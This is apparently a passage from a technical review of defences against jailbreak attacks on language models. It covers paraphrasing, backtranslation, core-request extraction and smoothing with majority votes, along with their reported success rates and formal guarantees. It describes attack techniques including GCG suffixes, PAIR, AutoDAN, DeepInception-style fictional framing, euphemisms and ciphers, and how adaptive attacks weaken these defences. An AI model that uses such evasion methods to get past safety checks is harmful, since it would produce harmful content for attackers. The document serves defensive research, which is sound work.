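Jain and colleagues' 5% is the outlier. Model size can't fully explain it, because Hu and colleagues also used a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. The choice of requests probably matters little. Ji and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench in the preprint and added 100 from JailbreakBench for the published version, and their figure changed by less than three points.

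The studies also measured success differently. Hu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which tends to exaggerate the attack success rate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score each answer for harm from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success. Even by that strict standard, 16% of the attacks succeeded.

The strength of the attack is a more promising explanation. Jain and colleagues' suffixes had to work on two models at once and succeeded less often even before paraphrasing, while Ji and colleagues built theirs against the model under test. But the attack's original strength wouldn't matter if paraphrasing removed it completely. Either part of the stronger attacks survives paraphrasing, or these versions of Vicuna answer more requests that have no suffix.

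Hu and colleagues' results suggest that some of a GCG attack's effect survives paraphrasing. Their Vicuna answered 20% of paraphrased GCG prompts and 8% of plain AdvBench requests. The gap is probably about six requests, since all their rates are even percentages, which suggests 50 requests per test. Paraphrasing may have turned some suffixes into readable instructions that still act as mild jailbreaks. This is less certain because Vicuna's own paraphrases also left most suffixes as readable instructions, and GCG still rarely succeeded, though a ten-way vote helped keep its success rate low.

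At best, therefore, a paraphrase returns a model to the rate at which it refuses plain harmful requests. Results on Llama 2, which refuses nearly all such requests, come closer to this. Paraphrased GCG prompts succeeded 2% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test, 4% in Hu and colleagues' and 10% in Ji and colleagues' preprint.

A single paraphrase did less against fluent attacks. In Ji and colleagues' published test on Vicuna, PAIR still had a success rate of 42.0% with paraphrasing, and PromptRS 56.0%. Hu and colleagues also tried DeepInception, which places the harmful request inside a fictional narrative, and its success rate on Vicuna stayed at 100%. The paraphraser restates the attacker's text, so it is likely to keep the story.

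### Backtranslation

Round-trip translation, which turns a prompt into another language and back again, has the same weakness because it also starts from the attacker's text. (Ji and colleagues' translation operation makes only the outward trip, into French, so its results don't measure the full round trip.) Backtranslation, as Wang and colleagues use the word, involves no second language. It reconstructs the user's request from the target model's answer:

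1. The target model answers the original prompt. If it refuses, the user receives a standard refusal.
2. Otherwise, a second model reads only the answer and guesses the request behind it. If several requests would fit, its instructions tell it to give the most harmful one.
3. The target model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user receives the standard refusal. If it doesn't, the user receives the answer from step 1.

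If the mail-fraud story from the previous section works, the answer contains instructions for mail fraud. The second model isn't given the fictional world or the demand to begin with "Sure", so the prompt it infers will probably be a plain request for those instructions, which the target model can refuse. The rewritten prompt serves only as a test, so an honest user who passes it gets exactly the answer that the undefended model would have given.

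The guess can be wrong, and a wrong guess could lead the system to refuse an honest request. Wang and colleagues therefore check whether the guessed request $S'$ would plausibly produce the answer $O$. They average the log-probability that the target model assigns to the answer's first $N$ tokens:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(O_i \mid S', O_1, \dots, O_{i-1}).$$

If $\ell$ falls below a threshold, the system ignores the guess and returns the original answer. This protects honest users, but an attacker might exploit it with a prompt that makes the model give a harmful answer in a form from which the request is hard to guess, such as a cipher.

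Wang and colleagues tested the defence on 50 AdvBench requests, using Vicuna-13B as the guessing model. They report the share of attacks stopped, and the table shows the equivalent attack success rates on Vicuna-13B. The AutoDAN attack uses a genetic algorithm to improve readable jailbreaks.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | Backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 16% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 96% | 70% | 4% |
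| PAIR, transfer | 92% | 20% | 6% |
| PAIR, adaptive | 92% | 96% | 44% |

Backtranslation did better than a paraphrase in every row, with the largest difference against AutoDAN. In the last row, where PAIR had access to the defended model's answers, a single paraphrase gave no protection on Vicuna, and backtranslation let through more than seven times as many attacks as in the transfer test. These rates count an answer that GPT-4 scored 9 out of 10 for harm as a successful defence, so attacks probably succeeded more often than the table shows.

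Wang and colleagues argue that backtranslation is harder to attack because the attacker controls the prompt but not the answer. The adaptive PAIR result suggests that the attacker has a fair amount of indirect control over the answer. PAIR can keep revising its prompt until the request inferred from the answer seems harmless, or until Vicuna agrees to the inferred request as well. This is harder against a model with better refusal training. On Llama 2, adaptive PAIR succeeded 6% of the time against backtranslation, 46% against paraphrasing and 36% with no defence.

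A simpler defence is to ask the target model whether its own answer is harmful. When Wang and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5, the adaptive PAIR attack succeeded 54% of the time, against 24% with backtranslation. GPT-3.5 was evidently better at refusing a plainly worded harmful request than at grading its own harmful answer. That is a reason to reconstruct the request, even though doing so takes two more model calls. The second call can stop as soon as it is clear whether the model is refusing.

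### Reducing a prompt to its core request

Three systems from 2025 look for the underlying request in the prompt itself, then use this shorter version in different ways. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) shows it to the target model along with the full prompt. *Summary the Savior* (Rahman and Harris, 2025) gives it to a classifier. CCFC, by Hu and colleagues, replaces the prompt with it in one run and surrounds the prompt with it in another. All three teams tested with ready-made attack prompts that took no account of the defence. Backtranslation's rise from 6% to 44% suggests how much an adaptive attack could change such results.

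SecurityLingua shortens a prompt by deleting words. A small trained network gives each word a probability of being worth keeping, and the system keeps those above 0.5. One example is a detective story set in a dystopia, whose hero trades in forbidden goods and never rejects a mission. The shortened version is "devise a theoretical plan for selling these illegal goods online". SecurityLingua adds this to the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions to the model, as a statement of what the user wants, and leaves the user's message unchanged.

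To train the network, Li and colleagues needed thousands of harmful prompts paired with short versions. They asked GPT-4o to write the short versions, but it refused for 73.7% of the malicious prompts. Mistral-Large wrote nearly all the rest, and a Llama model with its refusal training removed wrote the last 0.7%. Jain and colleagues gained a little extra safety when their rewriter refused, but refusals were an obstacle here because this defence needs a rewriter that will state a harmful request plainly.

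Li and colleagues ran JailbreakBench's attacks on Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With the defence, the average success rate fell from 35% to 1%, but in six of the twelve combinations of model and attack the undefended rate was already 4% or less. The results for attacks that often succeeded without the defence are more informative. PromptRS fell from 90% to 5% on Llama 2 and from 78% to 3% on GPT-4, and PAIR fell from 71% to 0% on GPT-3.5. In the Llama 2 test, the adversarial suffix was still in the prompt when the model answered, so a plain statement of the request was apparently enough to trigger a refusal in most cases.

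The method adds about 32 tokens and 25 milliseconds per prompt. With the defence, GPT-4's average score on four standard tests rose slightly, from 69.7 to 72.0, and it refused none of the questions. Keeping the original message protects honest users when the network deletes the wrong words. However, because the method can only delete words, it can't replace a euphemism with its meaning. If a story uses "cookies" to mean hateful remarks and includes a request for ways to distribute them, the shortened version will still refer to cookies.

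**Summary the Savior** summarises each prompt to decide whether the target model should see it. One fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model lists the harmful keywords in the prompt, and another writes a summary that focuses on them. A classifier then labels the summary harmful, harmless or ambiguous. The defence blocks harmful prompts and lets harmless ones through. It also lets ambiguous ones through, such as a writer's request for a convincing story about a drug dealer who escapes, but adds a message advising caution.

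Rahman and Harris compared classifiers given the summaries with classifiers given the original prompts. All eleven types reached 94% or 95% accuracy on the summaries, but none exceeded 81% on the prompts. Part of the reason is that the summariser is also instructed to classify the prompt and give reasons, so the classifier may be doing little more than repeating a verdict already in the summary. Llama-3.1 70B supplied both the correct labels and the model summaries for training, so the 95% largely measures agreement with that model.

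JailbreakBench's attacks on Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 and GPT-4 all had a 0% success rate except PAIR on Vicuna, which succeeded 22% of the time, down from 69%. Rahman and Harris trace PAIR's remaining successes to prompts that the classifier marked as ambiguous and Vicuna answered despite the warning. Blocking all ambiguous prompts would have stopped them, but it would also have raised Vicuna's refusals on a set of 200 mostly harmless prompts from 3% to 9%. The warning left refusals unchanged.

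Two features of the test make the zeros less impressive. Llama-3-70B judged the undefended answers but Llama Guard judged the defended ones, so part of any difference could come from the judges. The training data also drew on JailbreakBench and AdvBench, so it probably included many of the harmful requests used in the test, though without these attacks applied to them.

**CCFC** is the only one of the three in which the target model ever answers the short version alone. A language model, given a few worked examples, extracts the core request $Q$ from the full prompt $P$. Its instructions are to ignore roles, formatting directions and phrases such as "Begin your response with". This rule addresses a weakness in SemanticSmooth, whose seven operations all kept the demanded opening in the mail-fraud story. Because the extractor writes new text, it can also decode euphemisms, and the cookies story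 is one of its worked examples.

The target model then answers two prompts, $Q$ alone and a longer one made of $Q$, then $P$, then $Q$ again. The longer prompt keeps the user's details but moves any adversarial suffix away from the end. The system refuses if the target refuses either prompt or if a safety check finds either answer harmful. Otherwise, the user gets the answer to the longer prompt.

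Hu and colleagues list these attack success rates on Vicuna-7B. The DATDP defence asks a language model several times whether the prompt is harmful, without rewriting it.

| Attack | No defence | Paraphrase | DATDP | CCFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 26% | 2% | 2% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 8% | 2% |

The figures in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to four points, about as much as CCFC's advantage over DATDP in most rows. CCFC clearly beats paraphrasing, but these rates are for the whole system, including the safety check on the answers, so they don't show how much the extraction contributes.

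In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the rewrite failed and the safety check caught the attack. The attack casts the model as a hacker in a video game called "Cyber Infiltrator" and asks for a tutorial on breaking into government databases. The extractor should have removed the game, but the core request it produced still asked for a tutorial "in a fictional video game scenario". The target model answered both prompts, and the system refused only because the safety check found harmful content in the answer to the longer one.

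## How are the answers to several rewritten copies combined?

A rewriter's wording varies between attempts, so an attack that survives one rewrite may fail on another. Smoothing uses this variation by rewriting the prompt several times, having the model answer every copy, and taking a majority vote over the outcomes. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers add random noise to many copies of a picture and take the classifier's most common prediction.

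### The procedure

Ji and colleagues write $x$ for the user's prompt, $F$ for the target model and $N$ for the number of copies. SemanticSmooth then works as follows:

1. Draw an operation $T_i$ for each copy, either with equal probabilities or with probabilities that a trained network computes from the prompt.
2. Apply each operation to the original prompt, which gives the copies $x^{(i)} = T_i(x)$.
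3. Have the target model answer each copy separately, which gives $y^{(i)} = F(x^{(i)})$.
4. Have a judge $J$ label each answer, with $J(y^{(i)}) = -1$ for a refusal and $+1$ for compliance.
5. Take the more common label, $z = \text{mode}\big(J(y^{(1)}), \dots, J(y^{(N)})\big)$.
6. Return one answer at random from those with the label $z$.

They set $N = 10$. The target model writes both the ten rewrites and the ten answers, and GPT-3.5 labels each answer, so a single prompt takes about thirty model calls.

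GPT-3.5 also scored the experiments. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as a refusal, the vote may let that answer through and the scoring may then count the defence as successful.

Because of step 6, an honest user gets the answer to a rewritten prompt, whose meaning may have drifted from the original. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to decide whether to answer. If the vote favours answering, the system returns the target model's answer to the original question. Honest users therefore avoid the drift, but an attack that passes the vote presumably gets an answer to its unaltered prompt.

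With ten copies, the vote can end five to five, and Ji and colleagues' paper gives no rule for that case. The released code for *SmoothLLM* treats a prompt as a successful jailbreak only if more than half of the answers comply, so a tie counts as a refusal. Lin and colleagues also count a tie as a refusal, as does a third-party version of semantic smoothing in the PandaGuard package (Floyed, 2024, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.semantic_smoothllm*).

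### What a majority vote does to the odds

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that one copy of a given prompt leads to a refusal. If the copies are independent and ties count as refusals, the whole system refuses with probability

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

The table works this out for ten copies under both tie rules, and for two copies.

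| One copy refuses ($\alpha$) | Ten copies, six refusals needed | Ten copies, ties refused | Two copies, ties refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 5% | 15% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 37% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 95% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | over 99.9% | 99% |

A ten-way vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely with a single copy. If one rewritten copy stops an attack 70% of the time, the vote turns a fairly good defence into a strong one. If one copy stops it only 40% of the time, the vote weakens the defence, stopping the attack 17% or 37% of the time depending on how ties are broken. The paper doesn't state its tie rule, which is a significant omission.

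With only two copies, a single refusal is enough to block the prompt. This helps to explain why *SmoothLLM* reports such large gains from one extra query. With two copies and 10% of the characters replaced at random, GCG's success rate fell from 98.0% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52.0% to 3.1% on Llama 2. However, using two copies also blocks more harmless prompts. If each copy of a harmless prompt has a 10% chance of being refused, the prompt is blocked 19% of the time with two copies and almost never with ten.

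The calculation is also only valid if the judge classifies the answers correctly. When SmoothLLM changed 20% of the characters and used four copies or fewer, attacks sometimes succeeded more often than when it changed fewer characters. The target model replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges count such a reply as a jailbreak.

### Why ten copies are not ten separate chances

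For one fixed prompt, independence is a reasonable assumption if the rewriter and the target model sample afresh for every copy. The assumption can fail when $\alpha$ is an average over many prompts. An average of 0.7 could mean that every attack has a 70% chance of a refusal on each copy, and then ten copies raise the refusal rate to 85% or 95%. It could also mean that 70% of the attacks always fail and 30% always work, and then the refusal rate stays at 70% regardless of the number of copies.

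Something close to the second case is likely, because all ten copies carry the same harmful request, usually inside the same story, and share one rewriter and one target model. Whatever lets the attack through on one copy is probably present in the others.

Ji and colleagues' results allow a rough test. With GPT-3.5 as both the rewriter and the target model, they tried Jain and colleagues' defence, which paraphrases once, and their own paraphrase operation, which uses ten copies and a vote. The last column below is calculated from the first, assuming that every prompt has the same odds and that the attacker wins ties. It therefore shows the highest attack success rate one would expect if the copies were separate chances.

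| Attack | One paraphrase | Ten paraphrases and a vote | Expected from separate chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6.7% | 7.7% | under 0.1% |
| PAIR | 42.7% | 38.7% | 44% |
| PromptRS | 24.0% | 25.3% | 7% |
| StrongREJECT | 5.3% | 6.7% | under 0.1% |
| DAN | 14.7% | 13.3% | 1% |

The vote made almost no difference. PAIR's row is uninformative, because a vote has little effect when the odds are near even, but the other four attacks succeeded far more often than they would have if the outcome for each copy were independent. The two defences use different paraphrasing instructions, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the simplest explanation is that paraphrasing a particular prompt tends to work nearly every time or fail nearly every time.

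A coding error can make the copies more alike than the designer intended. In Floyed's version, the setting "random" is meant to pick one of six operations for each copy. The code overwrites the setting with the first operation it draws, then uses that operation for every later copy, including copies of later prompts, until the program creates a new defender. An operator who expects a mix of operations may therefore get ten copies all made by synonym replacement.

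### Random characters, masked words and rewrites

SmoothLLM uses the same vote but makes its copies by changing characters. It inserts random characters, replaces characters at scattered positions or overwrites one continuous patch. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt because the position of an adversarial suffix, if there is one, is unknown.

In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna, scattered replacement with ten copies cut GCG's success rate to 2.7%, lower than any of the seven rewrite operations alone. PAIR still succeeded 50.0% of the time, compared with 26.7% under summary. The SmoothLLM team also built an adaptive version of GCG. Since gradients can't pass through random character edits, they attacked a stand-in that adds noise to the model's internal representation of the tokens. The resulting suffixes did no better against the real defence than ordinary ones.

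Self-denoised smoothing masks random words and refills them, much as Li, Song and Qiu did for classifiers, but the target model does the refilling before it answers. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* because models often perform poorly on noisy text. Earlier smoothing methods for images needed a separately trained model to clean up the input. Refilling is of limited use against fluent attacks, because if the masks hide a few words of a role-play story, the model can roughly restore them from the surrounding text.

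DR-Smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, first alters characters or words at random, then rewrites the damaged copy using one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations. They measured the success rates of ready-made attacks when each operation was equally likely to be chosen. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Target model | Attack | No defence | SemanticSmooth | DR-Smoothing |
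|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 95.2% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | PAIR | 98% | 42% | 36% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 80% | 56% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GCG | 19.4% | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PAIR | 32% | 26% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 60% | 52% | 52% |

On these two models, adding noise before the rewrite roughly halves GCG's remaining success rate. The largest gain against a readable attack came on Llama 2, where AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 16% to 6%. Lin and colleagues also found that the amount of noise mattered more than the number of copies. On Llama 2, cutting the copies from ten to two raised GCG's success rate by half a point at most. This is expected when nearly every copy already leads to a refusal, especially as their tie rule refuses the prompt if one of the two copies is refused.

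### What a formal guarantee would require

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the outcome. For a smoothing defence, this requires a limit on what the attacker may alter, a way to calculate how far those changes can shift the vote, and enough copies to estimate the vote reliably.

Masking makes the calculation possible. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, let the model see only $k$ randomly chosen tokens out of the $n$ in the user's message. If the attacker has replaced $R$ of the tokens, the chance that a copy contains none of them is

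$$P_0 = \binom{n-R}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

A share $P_0$ of the copies are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the attacker can influence only the remaining $1 - P_0$. If a share $p$ of copies led to refusals before the attack, at least $p - (1 - P_0)$ still do afterwards. Most copies therefore still lead to refusals if $p - (1 - P_0)$ exceeds one half.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a message has 50 tokens and the attacker controls 20 of them, the length of the GCG suffixes in Ji and colleagues' tests. If each copy shows the model two tokens, $P_0$ is 0.36 and no certificate is possible. If each copy shows one token, $P_0$ is 0.6 and a certificate requires the model to refuse more than 90% of the time. Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from fragments. This helps when the samples are larger and the changes are smaller, but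 it requires access to the model's weights.

The published condition is also too lenient. It requires only that $p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the winning and losing labels. With two labels this reduces to $p_A > 1 - P_0$, which ensures that some refusals remain but not that they are a majority. The experimental result, which doesn't depend on this step, is that the defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%.

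The share $p$ is an estimate. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, an audit of six jailbreak defences, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) point out that a standard 95% confidence interval for $p$ can't lie entirely above one half with fewer than six copies, even if all of them agree. With ten copies, at least nine must produce refusals. SemanticSmooth acts on a six-to-four vote, but that is very weak evidence of how a vote on another ten copies would turn out.

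SmoothLLM's guarantee instead assumes that the suffix is $k$-unstable. If it is, $\alpha$ is the chance that at least $k$ of the random edits land in the suffix and change a character there. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states this assumption as an explicit condition and requires that $k$ not exceed the number of characters the defence edits. An attack written as a persuasive story has no fragile suffix, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

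Even GCG doesn't fully meet the condition. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* reports that its success rate on Llama 2 decays as more characters change but levels off at about 1.3% under scattered replacement. The paper therefore allows a suffix to survive $k$ or more changes with probability $\varepsilon$, which gives

$$\alpha \ge (1-\varepsilon)\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,\,m_S)}\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}\Big/\binom{m}{M}$$

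for a prompt of $m$ characters with a suffix of $m_S$, of which the defence changes $M$ in total. In the paper's worked example, a 240-character prompt has a 100-character suffix and the defence changes 24 characters. With $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\alpha$ comes to at least 0.93.

With that figure, the voting formula gives ten copies a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000. Ji and colleagues measured 1.3% for GCG on Llama 2 with the same type of noise and number of copies. That is only about two requests out of 150, which judging errors could explain, but a few suffixes that survive almost any edit would also produce such a gap. The example takes $\varepsilon$ from a success rate averaged over many suffixes, so it repeats the mistake of treating an average as every prompt's odds.

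Lin and colleagues offer a bound for any smoothing defence, SemanticSmooth included. To refuse with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the failure rate of the whole system, it is enough that

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}.$$

For ten copies and a 95% refusal rate, this requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.89. The exact calculation in the earlier table requires only about 0.7, although they call the bound tight. More importantly, the bound takes the refusal probability $\alpha$ as given, while an attacker tries to find a prompt for which it is low. They connect $\alpha$ to the amount of noise only by assuming that refusals rise at some minimum rate as the noise increases.

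SemanticSmooth makes no formal claim, and it's hard to see how it could in its present form. The designer of a masking defence knows the exact probability of every possible copy, but nobody knows those probabilities when a language model does the rewriting, and they depend on the attacker's text. Changing one word of the prompt could change all ten rewrites, so there is no counterpart to $P_0$. There is also no natural limit to place on the attacker's changes, since PAIR can reword the entire prompt while keeping the same request.

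The recent work does not certify defences that rewrite the prompt. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* lists meaning-preserving changes as future work, and Cheng and colleagues' method, despite its name "Certified Semantic Smoothing", hides tokens without rewording anything. A certificate for rewriting would probably need a proof that the rewriter gives nearly the same range of outputs for any two prompts that make the same request. Present rewriters seem far from meeting this condition, since 83 of 100 suffixes left a readable trace in Vicuna's paraphrases.

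## Should the operation be drawn at random or chosen by a learned policy?

A smoothing defence with several rewrite operations needs a rule for choosing which one to apply to each copy of a prompt. Ji and colleagues compared three rules. The simplest applies the same operation to all ten copies of every prompt. Uniform sampling picks one of the seven operations at random for each copy, with equal probability. Policy sampling also picks at random, but a small trained network first computes the seven probabilities from the prompt.

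A trained network could help because no fixed operation does well on both attacks and ordinary requests. On Vicuna, summary was the best of the seven operations against PAIR, but it cut the win rate on AlpacaEval from 86.9% to 63.1%. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of a baseline model. Spelling correction kept the win rate at 81.9% but was the worst against PAIR. A defence that summarised attacks and only corrected the spelling of other prompts would get the better of the two results on both tests.

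### How the policy works

The network has two parts. A pre-trained sentence encoder turns the prompt $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, with similar lists for prompts of similar meaning. A linear layer then turns that list into one score per operation, and the scores become probabilities in the usual way:

$$s(x) = W h(x) + b, \qquad \pi_\theta(T_j \mid x) = \frac{e^{s_j(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{7} e^{s_k(x)}}.$$

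Here $T_j$ is one of the seven operations and $\theta$ stands for the weights that training adjusts. The network runs once per prompt, and all ten copies draw from the same seven probabilities, so the policy adds little running time. On one GPU, a prompt took 51.4 seconds with policy sampling and 50.2 seconds with uniform sampling.

Training looks for the weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_a,\; T \sim \pi_\theta(x')}\big[-J(F(T(x')))\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_b,\; T \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[C(F(T(x)))\big],$$

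where $p_a$ is a collection of attacks, $p_b$ a collection of harmless prompts and $F$ the target model. The judge's label $J$ is $-1$ for a refusal, so the first term rewards refusing attacks. $C$ is $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for any other, so the second term rewards correct answers to harmless prompts.

Gradients can't pass through the rewriting and answering steps, so Ji and colleagues use a policy gradient method, which learns by trial and error. For each training prompt, the method draws an operation, obtains the reward $R$, and moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction $R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(T \mid x)$. A reward of $+1$ makes that operation more likely for similar prompts, and $-1$ makes it less likely.

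The reward depends on a single copy instead of the vote over ten. This reduces the compute needed for training, but one side effect is that training doesn't favour variety. If operation $j$ earns an average reward of $r_j(x)$ on a prompt, the expected reward is the weighted average $\sum_j \pi_\theta(T_j \mid x)\, r_j(x)$, which is highest when all the weight is on the best operation. A perfectly trained policy would therefore apply the same operation to all ten copies of a prompt, though the operation could differ between prompts.

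The second is that two improvements can earn the same reward but affect the vote by different amounts. Raising each copy's chance of refusal from 0.45 to 0.55 earns as much reward as raising it from 0.85 to 0.95. With ten copies, the first raises the chance of at least six refusals from 26% to 50%, while the second raises it from 99% to almost 100%.

The small training set has 50 GCG prompts, 50 PAIR prompts and 50 harmless prompts from InstFollow, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check. Ji and colleagues' released code trains a separate policy for each target model. They describe the training prompts as different from the test prompts, but they report results on 541 InstFollow instructions, which is the whole set, so it's unclear where the 50 harmless training prompts came from. The test attacks come from AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates. If the training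 attacks came from there too, some are probably requests for much the same thing as the test attacks.

### What the weights do to the vote

Suppose one operation leads the model to refuse a particular attack with probability 0.9, and another with probability 0.3. The table shows how the weights on the two operations affect the outcome, assuming the copies are independent.

| Weight on the better operation | Weight on the worse operation | Refusal per copy | At least six refusals in ten |
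|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.998 |

Changing the weights from equal to 0.8 and 0.2 raises the refusal rate by 18 percentage points for a single copy and by 32 points for the whole system.

An honest user doesn't get the same benefit from the vote. The user receives the answer to only one copy, so the expected quality of that answer is roughly the average over the operations drawn. Suppose the operation that stops the attack gives an honest user a good answer half the time, and the other does so nine times in ten. Equal weights give a good answer 70% of the time, however many copies there are, while the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 that worked well against the attack give 58%. A policy can improve on uniform sampling for both adversarial and honest prompts only if it weights the operations differently for each kind.

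### Uniform sampling works about as well as an average operation

The two tables give Ji and colleagues' results for transfer attacks and harmless tests. The third column is the plain average of the seven single-operation results. Lower scores are better for the five attacks and higher scores for the four harmless tests. OpenBookQA and PiQA are question-answering sets that test common-sense reasoning.

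**Vicuna-13B**

| Test | No defence | Average operation | Uniform | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 97.3% | 12.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| PAIR | 93.7% | 44.7% | 46.7% | 22.0% |
| PromptRS | 94.7% | 46.9% | 47.3% | 28.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.7% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 8.0% |
| DAN | 42.7% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 10.0% |
| InstFollow | 46.8% | 36.9% | 30.7% | 44.2% |
| AlpacaEval | 86.9% | 71.6% | 68.2% | 84.4% |
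| OpenBookQA | 76.4% | 69.6% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| PiQA | 68.4% | 58.5% | 56.9% | 67.4% |

**GPT-3.5**

| Test | No defence | Average operation | Uniform | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.3% | 10.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| PAIR | 76.0% | 26.8% | 30.7% | 6.7% |
| PromptRS | 85.3% | 19.2% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 10.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| DAN | 15.3% | 11.3% | 11.3% | 7.3% |
| InstFollow | 64.3% | 48.6% | 48.7% | 59.4% |
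| AlpacaEval | 94.8% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4% | 74.5% | 75.9% | 82.5% |
| PiQA | 81.2% | 65.4% | 63.2% | 78.5% |

On Vicuna, uniform sampling came within about two points of the average for single operations on every attack except GCG. The results suggest that PAIR prompts that beat one operation tend to beat most of the others. Mixing would help if the operations failed on different attacks, because the other copies could then outvote the failures. Mixing showed some benefit on GCG, but the four-point difference is only about six requests out of 150.

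On harmless tests, uniform sampling should score about the same as the average operation, but several of its scores are lower. On Llama 2, it won 62.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons, while the worst single operation won 68.5% and the average one 73.6%. Choosing operations at random shouldn't do worse than always using the worst one, so something else must have lowered the score. The policy's lead over uniform sampling may therefore overstate the value of learning. Its lead over the average operation is a safer measure and is still large, at 13 points for AlpacaEval on Vicuna and 8 on Llama 2.

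Policy sampling also beat the best single operation for each test in 24 of 27 comparisons across three models and nine tests, with two ties and one loss. This is a much harder comparison because the best operation varies from test to test. Many of the margins are small. Against PAIR on Vicuna, policy sampling's 22.0% was better than summary's 26.7% by only seven requests.

GPT-3.5 both scored the attacks and supplied the refusal labels in the reward, so the policy could have learned to favour operations whose answers GPT-3.5 tends to mistake for refusals. Ji and colleagues also scored the answers with GPT-4, on a scale from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a full jailbreak. PAIR on Vicuna scored 0.40 under uniform sampling and 0.18 under policy sampling, so GPT-3.5's misjudgements probably don't account for most of the gap.

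### Is the policy an attack detector?

The 2024 preprint of *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* plots the average probability that Vicuna's policy assigned to each operation. For GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, the policy favoured summary and markdown. For the harmless prompts in InstFollow and AlpacaEval, it favoured spelling correction and past tense, which change a prompt the least. The preprint also reports that the probabilities have low entropy, meaning they concentrate on a few operations, as the form of the reward would lead one to expect.

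Ji and colleagues wanted to choose an operation for each prompt partly because they expected different operations to work best against GCG and PAIR. But the trained policy treats both attacks much the same way, presumably because summary did best against both on Vicuna. Its choice of operation therefore depends mainly on whether the prompt looks like an attack.

It is therefore reasonable to infer that the policy works partly as an attack detector, though Ji and colleagues don't describe it as one. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the network couldn't distinguish attacks from harmless prompts and had to use the same operation for all of them. Going by the Vicuna results for the three kinds of training prompt, markdown would earn the highest reward. Markdown also has the lowest AlpacaEval score of the seven, at 60.1%. The policy's 84.4% is possible only because it treats harmless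 prompts differently. (The calculation uses results from votes, since the paper doesn't give single-copy rates.)

If the policy is mainly a detector, the natural comparison is a system that summarises prompts flagged as attacks and passes the rest through unchanged. Its classifier could use the same encoder and linear layer, trained on the same 150 prompts, but with two outputs, attack and harmless. The Vicuna results imply that, with a perfect classifier, 26.7% of PAIR attacks would succeed and the AlpacaEval win rate would stay at 86.9%, compared with 22.0% and 84.4% for the policy. Ji and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their results don't show how much choosing among seven operations adds to choosing between two.

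A classifier that good would make rewriting hard to justify, because the system could refuse whatever it flagged. To match the policy on PAIR and AlpacaEval, the classifier would have to catch about 77% of PAIR prompts and block no more than about 3% of harmless ones. The two detection-based defences in the paper's tests fell short. One uses the target model to classify the prompt as harmful or harmless. On Vicuna, it let through 32.7% of PAIR attacks and wrongly flagged 12.3% of AlpacaEval prompts. The other repeats the check on shortened versions of the prompt, which reduced PAIR's success rate to 15.3% but raised false alarms to 20.4%. However, both use Vicuna without training it to detect harmful prompts, whereas the policy was trained on 50 examples of PAIR.

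One advantage of rewriting over refusing is that mistakes do less harm. If the network wrongly classifies an honest user's prompt as an attack, the user still gets an answer, though it is based on a summary of the prompt and may be worse than usual.

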